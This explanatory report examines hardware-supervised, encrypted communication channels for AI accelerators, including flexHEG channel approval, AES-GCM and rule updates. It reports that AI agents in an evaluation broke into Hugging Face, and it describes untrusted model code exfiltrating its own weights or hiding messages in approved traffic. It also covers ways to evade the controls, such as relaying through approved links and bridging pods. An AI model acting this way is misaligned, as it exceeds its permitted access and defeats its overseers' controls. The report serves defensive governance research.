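# Restricting AI accelerators to encrypted, supervised communication channels

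## What passes in and out of an AI accelerator, and why restrict it?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or Google's TPU, together with its attached memory. Companies train and run large models in data centres, on thousands of accelerators at a time. To do useful work, an accelerator has to receive instructions and data and send out results. Whoever controls the connections that carry them controls what the chip can work on and who gets the results.

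Several groups of researchers want to build safeguards based on this fact. In their designs, a supervisor (a trusted processor running trusted code) controls the accelerator's connections. It approves each channel (a one-way connection from a named sender to a named receiver), holds the key that encrypts the channel's traffic, and lets data flow only to approved destinations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one detailed proposal, flexHEG. It uses a supervisor that outsiders can audit, called the Guarantee Processor, which shares a secure enclosure with one or more accelerators. The enclosure shows or responds to attempts to tamper with its contents.

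### One job through the hardware

A user's question to a chatbot might go to a model that is too big for a single accelerator and runs on Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators.

The question crosses the internet encrypted and enters through the data centre's outward-facing network, which engineers call the frontend or north-south network. Commonly, a gateway just inside the facility then removes the encryption, and the readable request travels over the internal network to a server, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026).

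An ordinary processor, the host CPU, receives the text and turns it into numbers. It sends these to the accelerator along with kernels, small programs that specify which arithmetic to do. The host has already loaded the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that define the model, from storage into the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory packaged right beside the chip. Anyone who can copy the contents of that memory has the model, or at least this accelerator's share of it.

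Since the model is spread over many accelerators, they must constantly pass intermediate results to each other. Inside the rack, these results cross NVLink, Nvidia's direct chip-to-chip connection. To reach another rack, they pass through a network card and over optical cables on the backend network, also called the east-west network. The links get slower with distance from the chip. For Nvidia's H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second to memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes per second over the PCIe connection that leads towards the wider network. The network card can read the accelerator's memory directly, so data can leave the server without the host CPU handling it.

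The answer returns by the same route as the question, through the host, the gateway and the frontend network. It is tiny compared with the traffic that produced it. Chat services usually stream an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token is sent with about 200 bytes of extra data, far more than the token itself.

Training sends different data over the same paths. Batches of text come in, and the accelerators exchange gradients, the corrections that each batch implies for the weights. Snapshots of the weights go out over the frontend network to storage, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Crashes are routine. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. A supervisor that forbade weights to leave the accelerator would make training impractical,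 so any rule about channels has to cover where the weights go and who can read them there.

Each server also has an easily overlooked connection to its own management network. A small separate computer called the baseboard management controller monitors physical conditions such as power use and reports them over this connection. The chatbot's answer never needs to travel over this network, but a scheme that guards only the fast links leaves this way out of the server open.

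One reason to supervise an accelerator's communication rather than its arithmetic is that the arithmetic reveals little about how the chip is being used. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator, looked at alone, may seem to be doing standard matrix multiplication. What the accelerators send to one another, and which ones communicate, shows much more clearly whether ten thousand of them are training one enormous model or serving ten thousand unrelated customers. A guard on the wires can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so auditors don't need to understand a proprietary chip.

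The supervising hardware cannot determine what people intend to do with an accelerator's output. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that searches software for security holes. The hardware cannot distinguish a recipient who intends to repair the holes from one who intends to exploit them, so about the best a supervisor can do is approve the recipient.

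### The cryptographic and security terms

Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. Its speed makes it the only realistic choice for heavy traffic, but both ends need the same key before they can start.

Public-key encryption avoids that problem by using a pair of keys. A device publishes one key and keeps the other private. Anybody can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The device can also sign a statement with its private key, and anybody with the public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the statement since it was signed.

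Public-key operations are slow, so practical systems use them once, at the start. The sender picks a random symmetric key, encrypts it with the receiver's public key and sends it. Both sides use this session key for the rest of the job, then discard it. A supervisor that controls who gets the session keys can decide who reads an accelerator's output, even when the output crosses untrusted cables and switches.

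Encryption alone does not protect a message from changes. With some fast ciphers, an attacker can flip a bit of the decrypted message by flipping the same bit of the encrypted one, without being able to read the message. Authenticated encryption lets the receiver detect such changes by attaching a short tag, which the sender computes from the message and the key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. The usual form is AES-GCM.

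All of this assumes that the supervisor is running the intended code. To help ensure this, secure boot makes the device check the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the low-level code that runs the hardware, at start-up and refuse anything unsigned. Rollback protection makes it also refuse old versions, which may have known flaws. Neither reliably stops an attacker with physical access to the chip. The attacker can swap the firmware and then, as Petrie and Aarne explain, disrupt the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check so that it wrongly passes. Such attacks are one reason the flexHEG designs put everything in a secure enclosure.

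Attestation lets people elsewhere check what a device is and what code it is running. The hardware signs a statement of both with a private key that nobody should be able to extract. Confidential computing combines attestation with hardware isolation, so that a customer can check a rented machine before sending it secrets that even the machine's operator cannot read. Attestation makes it harder to lie about a workload, but the owner can still run other software without attesting to it. This is why Petrie and Aarne class purely software-based schemes as a way to verify use, not to enforce limits on it.

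Two kinds of leak bypass encryption. A side channel is accidental. For example, a chip may draw slightly more power for some keys than for others, so an observer who measures the power can work out the key. In a covert channel, someone on the inside deliberately sends a message through something not meant to carry one, such as the gaps between packets or the filler bytes that pad a short packet to its minimum length. Usage of these terms varies. Cankaya and colleagues use "side-channel" for a sender who hides a signal in the polarisation of light in a fibre, because a physical property of the link carries the signal. It is a covert channel as defined here because the sender is acting deliberately. The distinction matters because careful design can reduce accidental leaks, but a deliberate sender will look for whatever the engineers missed.

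### Who wants to move what

An outside thief wants the model's weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes for a model the size of Llama 3's largest, stored at two bytes per number. Petrie and Aarne note that compromising a single device could be enough to steal them. The thief does not own the hardware, though a rogue employee working for the thief may be able to get physical access to it. The owner and the supervisor both want to prevent this theft, and encryption provides most of the protection because anyone who taps the cable gets only unreadable data.

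The threat is very different when the adversary is the owner, a company or state that accepted a rule and now wants to get around it. The owner has the building, the power supply and the accelerators. It wants to bring in undeclared work and get the results out, or to connect clusters it declared as separate, for instance through a hidden bridge device. Petrie and Aarne mostly treat such an owner as a covert adversary, one that cheats only where it expects not to be caught. This keeps a company's conspiracy small, because any employee might talk, although Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state could assign hundreds of specialists, or thousands if it had decided to break a treaty openly and no longer cared about detection.

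The owner has one disadvantage compared with the thief, because evading a licensing rule might mean modifying thousands or even millions of accelerators. If the owner is acting covertly, an enclosure that shows inspectors signs of tampering may therefore be enough. An openly defiant owner will not let inspectors in, so the enclosure has to disable the accelerator by itself if someone tampers with it.

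Another possible threat is the code running on the accelerator, which may be a customer's program on a rented machine or an AI model that its operator does not fully trust. This code might try to send out other customers' data, its own weights, or instructions to a program elsewhere. It controls no hardware, cannot open an enclosure, and in a sound design never receives the encryption keys. But it does control the content of the data it sends through approved channels and, to some extent, the timing. Encryption does not prevent it from smuggling out a message this way, because the supervisor encrypts the message along with everything else and delivers it to the approved recipient.

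This adversary gets the least attention in the flexHEG work. In all four threat scenarios that Petrie and Aarne set out (domestic oversight, treaty verification, treaty enforcement and protection against theft), the attackers are people or states. Petrie and colleagues do discuss AI systems escaping human control, but chiefly as a result of states racing each other, and the remedies they propose are capability tests and limits on training. Adversaries can also combine, and the hardest case is probably an owner who writes the code and so has both a sender inside the enclosure and a receiver outside it.

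### Where the idea came from

The early proposals of 2024 were about governing the chip itself. In January the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. CNAS (2024) called the approach "on-chip governance" in its announcement. In April James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) gave a design for firmware that disables a chip unless it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator.

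A licence of that kind controls whether a chip may run, but not which other chips it may communicate with. A closer precursor of channel control is "Fixed Set", from a January 2024 RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. Petrie and Aarne liken it to their own idea of confining a training run to a limited number of accelerators by letting only those accelerators decrypt the traffic. Later that year, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* listed a similar scheme, "bandwidth bottlenecking", which allows fast communication only among a certain number of chips.

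David "davidad" Dalrymple originated the concept of FlexHEG. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, circulated in summer 2024 (version 1.2 is dated August). It called for a check that nobody could bypass without permanently ruining the device, and for rules that decision-makers could change without new hardware. It already included an interlock, a component that traffic must pass through, but its example was of instructions entering the accelerator. It also suggested encrypting weights so that only specific devices could use them.

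*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report dated 23 August 2024, extends supervision to data moving in both directions. It places the supervisor between the accelerator and everything outside it, where it can block or encrypt anything entering or leaving, and adds encrypted links between accelerators. A three-part series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, followed in April 2025. The technical volume describes how accelerators form an encrypted cluster, with an option to seek outside approval for each connection. The last volume, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers uses between states.

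In the original vision, chips would enforce an agreed set of rules by themselves, and the authorities would not know where the chips were or what they were doing. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions, because malicious intent is not visible on a chip and nobody could justify so much trust in a device without a record of real use. Their 2025 version is somewhat less ambitious, allowing occasional physical inspections and supervisors that only verify and never enforce.

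### Readable to whom?

Encrypting the traffic between accelerators hides it from a thief tapping the cable, but also from an inspector who wants to know whether those accelerators are training a forbidden model.

To restrict where data goes, a supervisor needs to control the encryption keys but doesn't need to understand the data. Checking what the data is, or whether a permitted answer has something hidden in it, requires a point at which the data is readable.

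The designs put that point in different places. In flexHEG it is inside the enclosure, where the supervisor can inspect data before encrypting it for transmission. Cankaya and colleagues instead guard the boundary of a whole data centre, with a device just behind the gateway, where the transport encryption has already been removed. If traffic stays encrypted beyond the gateway, they have the owner store the session keys so that a separate checking facility can decrypt the recorded traffic after the session ends. This later check can expose a violation but not prevent it. Determining which position can be made impossible to bypass is a difficult hardware problem.

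Any point where data can be read is also a target. CNAS cites the National Security Agency's Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in back door for government officials, as an example of what to avoid. The flexHEG proposal would publish the supervisor's design and code, keep the checking local and never let the device report to anyone without the owner's permission. The design by Cankaya and colleagues requires less trust in people. It gives the inspector only hashes, short fingerprints that commit the owner to the data without revealing it, and the owner monitors the inspector's line to make sure it carries nothing else.

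## How does supervisory code decide which channels may open?

The supervisor works from a list of permitted senders and receivers and blocks everything else. Security engineers call this default denial. An accelerator starts with no channels and gets one only when somebody requests it and the rules allow it. A list of forbidden destinations would be much weaker, because the owner could bypass it by plugging in a device that nobody had thought to forbid.

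### Asking for a channel

Petrie and Aarne set out a seven-step procedure for forming an encrypted cluster. The first three steps settle who may send to whom, and the other four deliver and load the session keys.

Before a job begins, the operator declares every pair of devices that might need to communicate, identifying each device by its unique ID. Since channels are one-way, a reply needs its own pair. The pairs form a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each supervisor then searches the graph for the devices its own accelerator will have to send to.

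Next, the supervisor needs the public key of each device on its list to deliver its session key. It can send the list to an outside authority, which a regulator or a treaty body might run. If the authority agrees, it sends back the public keys with a certificate of approval, and it can limit bandwidth or time. Alternatively, the supervisor can look up the keys in a table on the device itself, without contacting the authority.

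A small cluster might have four accelerators, A to D, and a gateway G that leads out of the data centre. A chatbot's model is spread over A, B and C, which process each question in that order, while D is idle. Apart from the channels that bring questions in, the operator declares three one-way channels (A to B, B to C and C to G), and the authority approves all of them. A's supervisor then has a key for B, B's has a key for C, and C's has a key for G. D's supervisor has no keys, so D can't send anything.

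Suppose a program on A tries to send data directly to G. A's supervisor has no key for G, so it requests one from the authority. The authority denies the request because the approved graph has no arrow from A to G. A's owner might well find G's public key elsewhere, since public keys aren't secret, but G's supervisor can still require a certificate covering A before it accepts A's session key, and no such certificate exists. Petrie and Aarne make this check at the receiving end optional. Leaving it out seems unwise, because a single corrupted supervisor could then send to any device whose public key it had.

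With a local table, the same request might succeed, because the table contains all the keys, including G's, and no outside party can refuse the request. A's supervisor will open the channel unless its own rules forbid it, so security depends on the rules programmed into it beforehand.

### An authority or a table?

An authority that approves every cluster learns which devices will work together, and so roughly how big each job is, before the job starts. Petrie and Aarne think this could be a useful level of transparency between countries. They give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for serving customers and 20% for training, when the whole building is working on one training run. Records of connections could expose the lie, because they would show links between accelerators that were supposed to be working separately. The records would not expose a developer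 who splits one long training run into shorter ones and passes them off as unrelated.

The authority doesn't see the data or the model, but a company might object even to sharing the graph, because anyone who can read the authority's files can tell from a request to connect 50,000 accelerators that something large is about to begin.

The authority is also a single point of failure. If its servers go down or it stops answering requests, no new channels open, and existing ones close as their time limits run out. Large training runs would be disrupted quickly, because any restart that brought in a replacement accelerator would need a fresh approval. Meta's Llama 3 run was interrupted almost nine times a day.

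A local table avoids both problems, but someone, normally the manufacturer, has to write it and keep it up to date. Nvidia already supports a similar lookup for checking attestations at sites with no outside connection. Anyone who could add a false entry to the table could pass off an unsupervised machine as an approved accelerator. For agreements between countries, Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that each party monitoring the factories publish its own table so that others can compare them.

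They mention that a central service would have the practical advantage of reducing slow public-key cryptography. If 10,000 accelerators all need to send directly to one another, there are almost 100 million one-way channels.

### Limits and withdrawal

The conditions attached to an approval can matter as much as the approval. Suppose the authority limits the channel from C to G to one megabyte per second. At roughly 200 bytes per token, that allows about 5,000 tokens per second, which is plenty for a small chatbot. Copying 810 gigabytes of weights through the same channel would take more than nine days. If the permission also expires after 24 hours, a thief could copy only about a tenth of the weights before someone has to decide whether to renew it. The authority would have to track the total data sent across renewals, or the thief could continue the next day.

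Time limits are also the closest the procedure comes to a way of withdrawing permission, since none of its seven steps covers revocation. Shorter permissions make withdrawal quicker, but supervisors must return to the authority more often, which makes its failures more disruptive. Each sender also uses one session key for all its receivers, so to cut off one receiver, it would have to issue a new key to all the others. No form of revocation can recall data that has already arrived.

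### Default denial inside a single chip

In *A Trust-minimized Platform for Secure AI Accelerator Integration*, Pauls, Haas and Verma apply the same principle within a single chip. They build on M3, a combined chip design and operating system that divides a chip into tiles. Each tile has a processor or an accelerator, some memory, and a gatekeeping circuit called a trusted communication unit. The tiles share a network, but the communication units block every transfer unless the operating system has set up a channel for it. The operating system runs on its own tile and can remove a channel at any time, so M3 supports direct revocation, which flexHEG's procedure lacks.

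One example is a voice assistant that runs entirely on a home server. One accelerator turns speech into text, another works out what the speaker wants, and an ordinary processor updates the calendar. The speech accelerator receives the microphone data and may pass text to the second accelerator. The same chip has a 5G modem, but it belongs to a different application and the speech accelerator has no channel to it. This restriction is useful because many accelerator designs are secret, so a buyer can't check what else the accelerators might do. The accelerator's tile contains a small extra processor that takes instructions from the operating system, and the accelerator can reach only certain regions of the tile's memory.

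In a chip layout with 11 tiles, the communication unit took up about 8% of the accelerator's tile. That is encouraging, but Pauls and colleagues report only the chip area and don't describe any attempts to break the isolation. Their accelerator also performs only 32 billion operations per second. An H100 can perform about 60,000 times as many, so the overhead of guarding a data-centre chip could be quite different.

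In M3, the owner's operating system approves the channels, which protects the owner from an accelerator of unknown quality. The owner can't have that role in flexHEG, because the owner may be the one trying to cheat.

### Approving a group instead of each channel

RAND's "fixed set" is a cruder rule that needs no approvals while the chips are running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would work. Somebody assembles a group of chips into a pod and authorises each chip to communicate at high speed only with the others. Communication with anything outside the pod is very slow. The chips test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any.

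If A, B and C formed a pod, all six one-way channels between them would be open, although the chatbot needs only two. The extra channels make no difference to a rule about the size of training runs, because the regulator cares how many chips are working together, not which way the data flows. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, an American policy proposal, lists selling chips in fixed sets as one way to make them less useful in restricted regions.

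A fixed set of chips causes problems when chips break. O'Gara and colleagues list the secure replacement of broken chips as an unsolved problem, since a cheat could try to abuse any procedure for swapping in a new one. They discuss an alternative in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and a cap on how many others it may communicate with. A regulator could raise or lower the cap, and chips would check it periodically and drop connections if it had fallen. This is more practical for the operator, but attackers could target the message that raises the cap.

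In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues adapt the fixed set into a rule for small clusters. By default, a chip communicates with others only at very low bandwidth. When a user requests a cluster with higher bandwidth, the chips confirm with each other which chips belong to it and that their total computing speed is below a threshold. Traffic leaving the cluster stays slow. The limit could be an average over several days, which would let the user load data quickly at the start and remove results at the end. Fast backups would also be possible if only the same cluster could decrypt them.

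These rules all depend on powerful AI systems needing fast links between their parts, which may not remain true. Petrie and colleagues point to "mixture of experts" systems, which they describe as several networks that each handle certain inputs and rarely need to communicate. Someone could train each expert in a separate cluster, and no supervisor could easily detect that its expert was part of a larger system. They expect smaller experts to perform somewhat worse, so a size limit would still have some effect. O'Gara and colleagues worry more generally that techniques for training over slow connections are improving.

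They also describe an attack that needs very little tampering. Two pods can train copies of the same model on different data, as long as they regularly exchange and average their gradients. An owner could compromise just a few chips in each pod and use them to carry the averaged gradients between the pods.

### Approved channels can be joined end to end

In the earlier example, A's data can reach the gateway G without any tampering, even though the authority refused A a channel to G. A sends a file to B over an approved channel. The program on B copies the file into its own output, which B's supervisor encrypts and sends to C, also over an approved channel. C then passes the file to G in the same way.

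Every supervisor followed the rules here. The authority approved pairs of devices, but where data can end up depends on every route through the graph. The arrows lead from A to B, then C, then G, so all three can receive whatever A has. To keep A's data from reaching G, the authority would have to remove at least one arrow from every route between them. There is only one route here, and the chatbot stops working if any arrow in it is removed. In a real cluster, where nearly every accelerator can reach every other in a few steps, one approved link to a gateway effectively connects them all to it.

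The relay needs the programs on B and C to pass the data along. If A and B belong to different customers and B's owner doesn't want to cooperate, pairwise approval may be enough. If one company writes the software for all of them, pairwise approval offers no protection beyond the limits on each link. Those limits still apply because relayed data can't travel faster than the slowest link on its route. The one-megabyte limit on the channel from C to G would slow A's file as much as C's own. If there were several separate routes out, their limits would add up.

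Supervisors can stop data from reaching a forbidden destination through a series of approved steps if the data carries a label restricting where it may go. Dorothy Denning described this approach in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). When a program combines two pieces of information, the result gets a label at least as strict as both. A simple version for the cluster would use a list of contributors as the label. Data from A starts with the label {A}, which becomes {A, B} after B works on it and {A, B, C} after C does. If G may receive only data whose label contains nothing besides B and C, C's supervisor must refuse to send it this data.

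The flexHEG designers describe a mechanism that could do much the same job as Denning's, though in different terms. Petrie and Aarne want to count how many arithmetic operations went into a model, even if the work moved between many accelerators. First, the operator switches off every accelerator long enough to clear its memory. Each supervisor then creates a new session ID and sets its count to zero. Whenever a supervisor sends data, it attaches a log of every accelerator that could have influenced that data, with a count for each. The receiving supervisor adds any new accelerators to its own log and keeps the higher count for the others.

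Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The log lists 2,000 and 1,000 separately, for a total of 3,000. If the accelerators passed along only a running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

For a million accelerators, the log would be about 30 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne consider insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. That would be large for a short message, but they suggest that some accelerators could summarise the counts for a whole group. In the relay, the log would reach C with A's entry in it, and C's supervisor could refuse to pass the data on to G.

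Data that leaves the supervised system and comes back is harder to track, because it returns without its log. An owner could disguise the results of one training run as fresh training data for the next. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor inspect incoming data and vouch for its hash, or else delaying the data's entry. If each run could use at most 10<sup>26</sup> operations and its results could not re-enter for three months, accumulating 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take well over two years.

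If the supervisor treats the accelerator as a black box, it can use labels or logs to track A's data into B, but not to determine which of B's later outputs depend on that data. To be safe, it must treat all of them as dependent until somebody clears B's memory. In the chatbot cluster, every answer would therefore carry A's label, and a strict rule that nothing from A may reach G would block them all.

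So there has to be an exception for answers, and someone has to decide how much it should allow. It could allow a limited number of bytes per day, or only text, though a program could still hide something in the text. The rule for weights can be much stricter, because they never need to reach a user. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a supervisor should release weights only in a form that other supervisors with the same policy can decrypt. The rule then passes from one accelerator to the next along with the weights, so C would not send them to G in readable form, however they got to C.

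### When the approved recipient acts on the output

The evaluation organisation METR reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. How much could a supervisor at the accelerator do about an incident like this?

Supervising an accelerator's channels would probably not do much to prevent attacks by an AI agent. An agent consists of a model, which runs on the accelerator and writes commands as text, and a host computer, which carries them out. The agent can't work unless the accelerator can send text to the host, so the host will be an approved recipient. A supervisor could stop the accelerator from contacting an outside company directly and limit how much text the host receives. But a command that attacks a company may be no longer than one that runs a harmless test, and both go to the same approved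 host.

Stopping the attack would require extending the approved graph past the host. The authority could require the host to run its own supervisor, which blocks all outgoing connections except those on a list. The accelerator's supervisor could check the host's attestation and refuse to send anything to a host running other software. The list of approved channels would then have to cover every machine that acts on the accelerators' output. An agent that needs the open internet to do its job could not work under such a list.

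### Who may change the rules?

Anyone who can replace a supervisor's code can approve any channel, whatever the authority has decided. FlexHEG supervisors would therefore accept new code only if several parties had signed it, with at least k signatures from n authorised signers. The supervisor would compute a hash of the proposed code, check each signature against it, and install the code once it had counted valid signatures from k different authorised signers.

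Raising k makes it harder to push through a bad rule but easier to block a good one. If five of seven parties must sign, an attacker has to steal keys from five parties or coerce them into signing, but any three parties can block a change by refusing. In general, when k of n parties must sign, n − k + 1 of them can block a change. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority for replacing the whole system and fewer signatures for adjusting a number within an agreed range. An update could also change who can sign future updates, so signers would need to check that kind of update especially carefully.

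Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Without one, the other states could join together to slow down a type of chip that only one country uses. Their basic proposal is a small group of approvers who must all sign any new rule. The drawback is that the approver least worried about a risk decides how strict the rules are.

Signed updates have no effect if owners don't install them. This is fine when owners only need to prove which rules they are following, because the attestation will show which version they have. To enforce new rules, the designers would give each version an expiry date, perhaps a month away for early versions and three months once the code is stable. The supervisor would need a secure clock to check the date. It could count the accelerator's working cycles instead, but then an owner could save up permitted time by leaving chips idle. Owners could receive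 updates by any route, including hand delivery to a site with no network connection.

Expiry dates create a new danger, because every accelerator locks if the approvers can't agree on the next version. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state might exploit this by finding a way to free its own chips from the rules and then refusing to sign anything, so that everyone else's chips stop working. They propose letting a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing version.

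All the approvers might also agree on stricter rules while a few of them secretly sign an extension of the old ones for use in their own data centres. Attestation would catch this on chips that inspectors can reach, but a government could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a supervised device that will not sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to future research.

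A permanent fallback would make a deadlock less worrying. When the current version of the supervisory code expires, the accelerator would return to a basic set of rules that no later update could remove. These rules might allow any computation in a small enough cluster, or the use of certain models that an authority had once approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights.

It is difficult to decide how much the fallback should allow. If it is generous, owners can ignore new rules and use the fallback instead, but if it is very restrictive, it offers little protection. Aarne and Petrie also think it would be technically very challenging to include in early versions. A security flaw in the fallback would be permanent unless the owners agreed to fix it, because the fallback is designed so that nobody else can change it.

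### The power to disable and to spy

An accelerator is useless without channels, so an authority that can refuse them can shut it down. If the authority keeps a record of its approvals, it can also watch what the accelerator's owner is doing, at least in outline. Critics of hardware controls fear that governments will use these powers for purposes unrelated to AI safety.

Governments and chipmakers were already arguing about security controls in AI chips in 2025. That May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act, which would require high-performance AI chips to contain security mechanisms before export. The Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that these might include periodic checks of a chip's location. In July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed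 for the Chinese market. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in August in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no such features and should not, because hackers would exploit them. He did not object to monitoring software that customers knowingly choose to run.

The supporters of flexHEG share some of these concerns. IFP (the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank) argues in an essay that the present choice is between no oversight and intrusive oversight. It proposes the same solution as flexHEG, an open design with local checks, and estimates that a three-year research programme would cost about $30 million. Petrie and colleagues add that the supervisors would go into data-centre chips, not personal devices. They also argue that a determined government doesn't need flexHEG, because it could allow only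 licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips and order them to monitor their customers.

This is a fairly persuasive answer to the fear of spying, because owners could check for themselves what a supervisor sends out. A supervisor that uses a local table doesn't need to report its connections to anyone. If the system only verifies claims, the owner can also refuse an improper request, though refusing might have political consequences.

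The fear of being shut down is harder to answer. Companies can see from published code that a supervisor needs a signature to keep working, but they can't be sure the signature will arrive next month. Requiring several countries to agree on the general rules does not protect a company from its own government if that government alone issues its licences. Aarne and Petrie accept that such licences would give governments substantially more power over individual users, and that governments could abuse it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* estimates that existing chips with the right security features could support licensing within a year.

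One proposal is to let a chip accept a licence from any one of several major states. Disabling someone's accelerators would then require all of those states to refuse a licence. But a single friendly state could also keep a rule-breaker's accelerators running when all the others wanted them switched off.

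## How does encryption keep data to the approved recipients, and what does it cost?

Approving a channel does not stop others from listening, so the last four steps of Petrie and Aarne's procedure turn the approved list of senders and receivers into a set of keys. Without a key, devices not on the list cannot read the traffic.

### Delivering the keys

In step four, each supervisor picks a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts everything its accelerator sends. In step five, the supervisor encrypts a copy of this key for each approved receiver, using that receiver's public key, and sends out the copies. The receiving supervisors decrypt their copies in step six and can check that the sender is approved. In step seven, they load the keys into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

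In the small chatbot cluster, A may send to B, B to C, and C to the gateway G. A's supervisor encrypts its session key for B only. B's supervisor therefore holds its own key for sending to C and A's key for reading what A sends. D's supervisor receives no keys, so even if someone secretly connects D to the cable between A and B, D can't read the traffic.

Public-key encryption is used only to deliver the AES-GCM keys. It is several orders of magnitude slower than AES-GCM, according to *CryptMPI* (2020), a paper on encrypting messages between machines in a cluster.

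The seven steps leave out some protections that a finished protocol would need. Anybody can encrypt a message with B's public key, so B's supervisor needs proof that a session key came from A. The approval certificate shows only that A may send to B, so A's supervisor could sign the encrypted key to prove that A sent it. The signature should also cover a value that changes each time, such as a job number. Otherwise, an attacker could resend an old session key with old traffic. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), the AES-GCM standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires protection against this kind of replay.

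A thief could also record encrypted traffic, later break into one of the receiving enclosures, extract its private key and use it to recover the old session keys. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), a design for a secure accelerator, avoids this by having the two sides agree on each session key through temporary secrets, which they can then delete. FlexHEG could probably adopt the same method, though the two supervisors would have to exchange messages before any data could flow.

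### How AES-GCM hides data and detects changes

AES uses a key to turn a 16-byte block into another 16-byte block that looks random to anyone without the key. AES-GCM uses AES to make a random-looking pad, which it combines with the data, so the data itself never goes through AES. The sender gives each packet a nonce, a 12-byte number that it must never reuse with the same key. It adds a 4-byte block number to the end of the nonce and encrypts the result to make a 16-byte pad. It then combines the pad with 16 bytes of data using XOR, which flips each data bit where the pad has a 1. For the next 16 bytes, it raises the block number by one and makes a new pad.

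The receiver makes the same pads from the key and the nonce, which the sender includes unencrypted with the packet, and applies XOR again to undo the flips. For example, with a four-bit pad instead of a 16-byte one, XOR of the data 1011 and the pad 0110 gives 1101, and XOR of 1101 and the same pad gives the original 1011.

The pads don't depend on the data, so hardware can prepare them before the data arrives and work on many blocks at once. Petrie and Aarne note that specialised hardware can therefore encrypt with almost no delay. The hardware calculates the authentication tag afterwards and sends it separately, so the receiver must either wait for the tag or start work on the data before knowing whether it is authentic.

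To make the tag, the sender first encrypts a block of zeros to get a secret number H, which Dworkin calls the hash subkey. It takes the blocks of encrypted data X<sub>1</sub> to X<sub>m</sub> and calculates

X<sub>1</sub>·H<sup>m</sup> + X<sub>2</sub>·H<sup>m−1</sup> + … + X<sub>m</sub>·H

in a special arithmetic where addition is XOR and every result fits into 16 bytes. Finally, it hides the result with one more pad made from the same nonce. The blocks also include the packet's header, which stays readable so that switches know where to send the packet. An attacker who changes the destination in the header therefore spoils the tag as surely as one who changes the data.

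Both protections fail if a nonce repeats. Suppose the sender encrypts 0010 with the pad it already used for 1011, which gives 0100. An eavesdropper who applies XOR to the two encrypted messages, 1101 and 0100, cancels out the pad and gets 1001, the XOR of the two original messages. An eavesdropper who knows or guesses that one original was 0010 can then work out that the other was 1011.

The tags have the same weakness. XORing two tags made with the same nonce removes the pad that hid them and leaves an equation in which H is the only unknown. For a packet of 4 kilobytes (KB), the equation has at most a few hundred solutions, which an attacker can test one by one. According to Dworkin, the attacker is likely to learn H but not the AES key, a narrower claim than Petrie and Aarne's that reusing a nonce could let attackers infer the secret key. H lets the attacker produce valid tags for altered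 packets, though it doesn't help decrypt other packets. An attacker who also knows what a packet originally contained can replace its contents with anything of the same length.

### Running out of nonces

One way to avoid repeats is to choose every nonce at random. There are 2<sup>96</sup> possible nonces, but the chance of a repeat grows with the number of pairs of messages, which rises much faster than the number of messages. NIST therefore limits a key to 2<sup>32</sup> messages, or about 4.3 billion, if the nonces are random. That many messages form about 2<sup>63</sup> pairs, so the chance that any two share a nonce is about 1 in 2<sup>33</sup>, or one in 8.6 billion.

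Accelerators reach this limit quickly. The fastest network cards that Petrie and Aarne mention carry 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second. With 4 KB packets, that is about 24 million packets per second, so the card uses up its 2<sup>32</sup> messages in just under three minutes.

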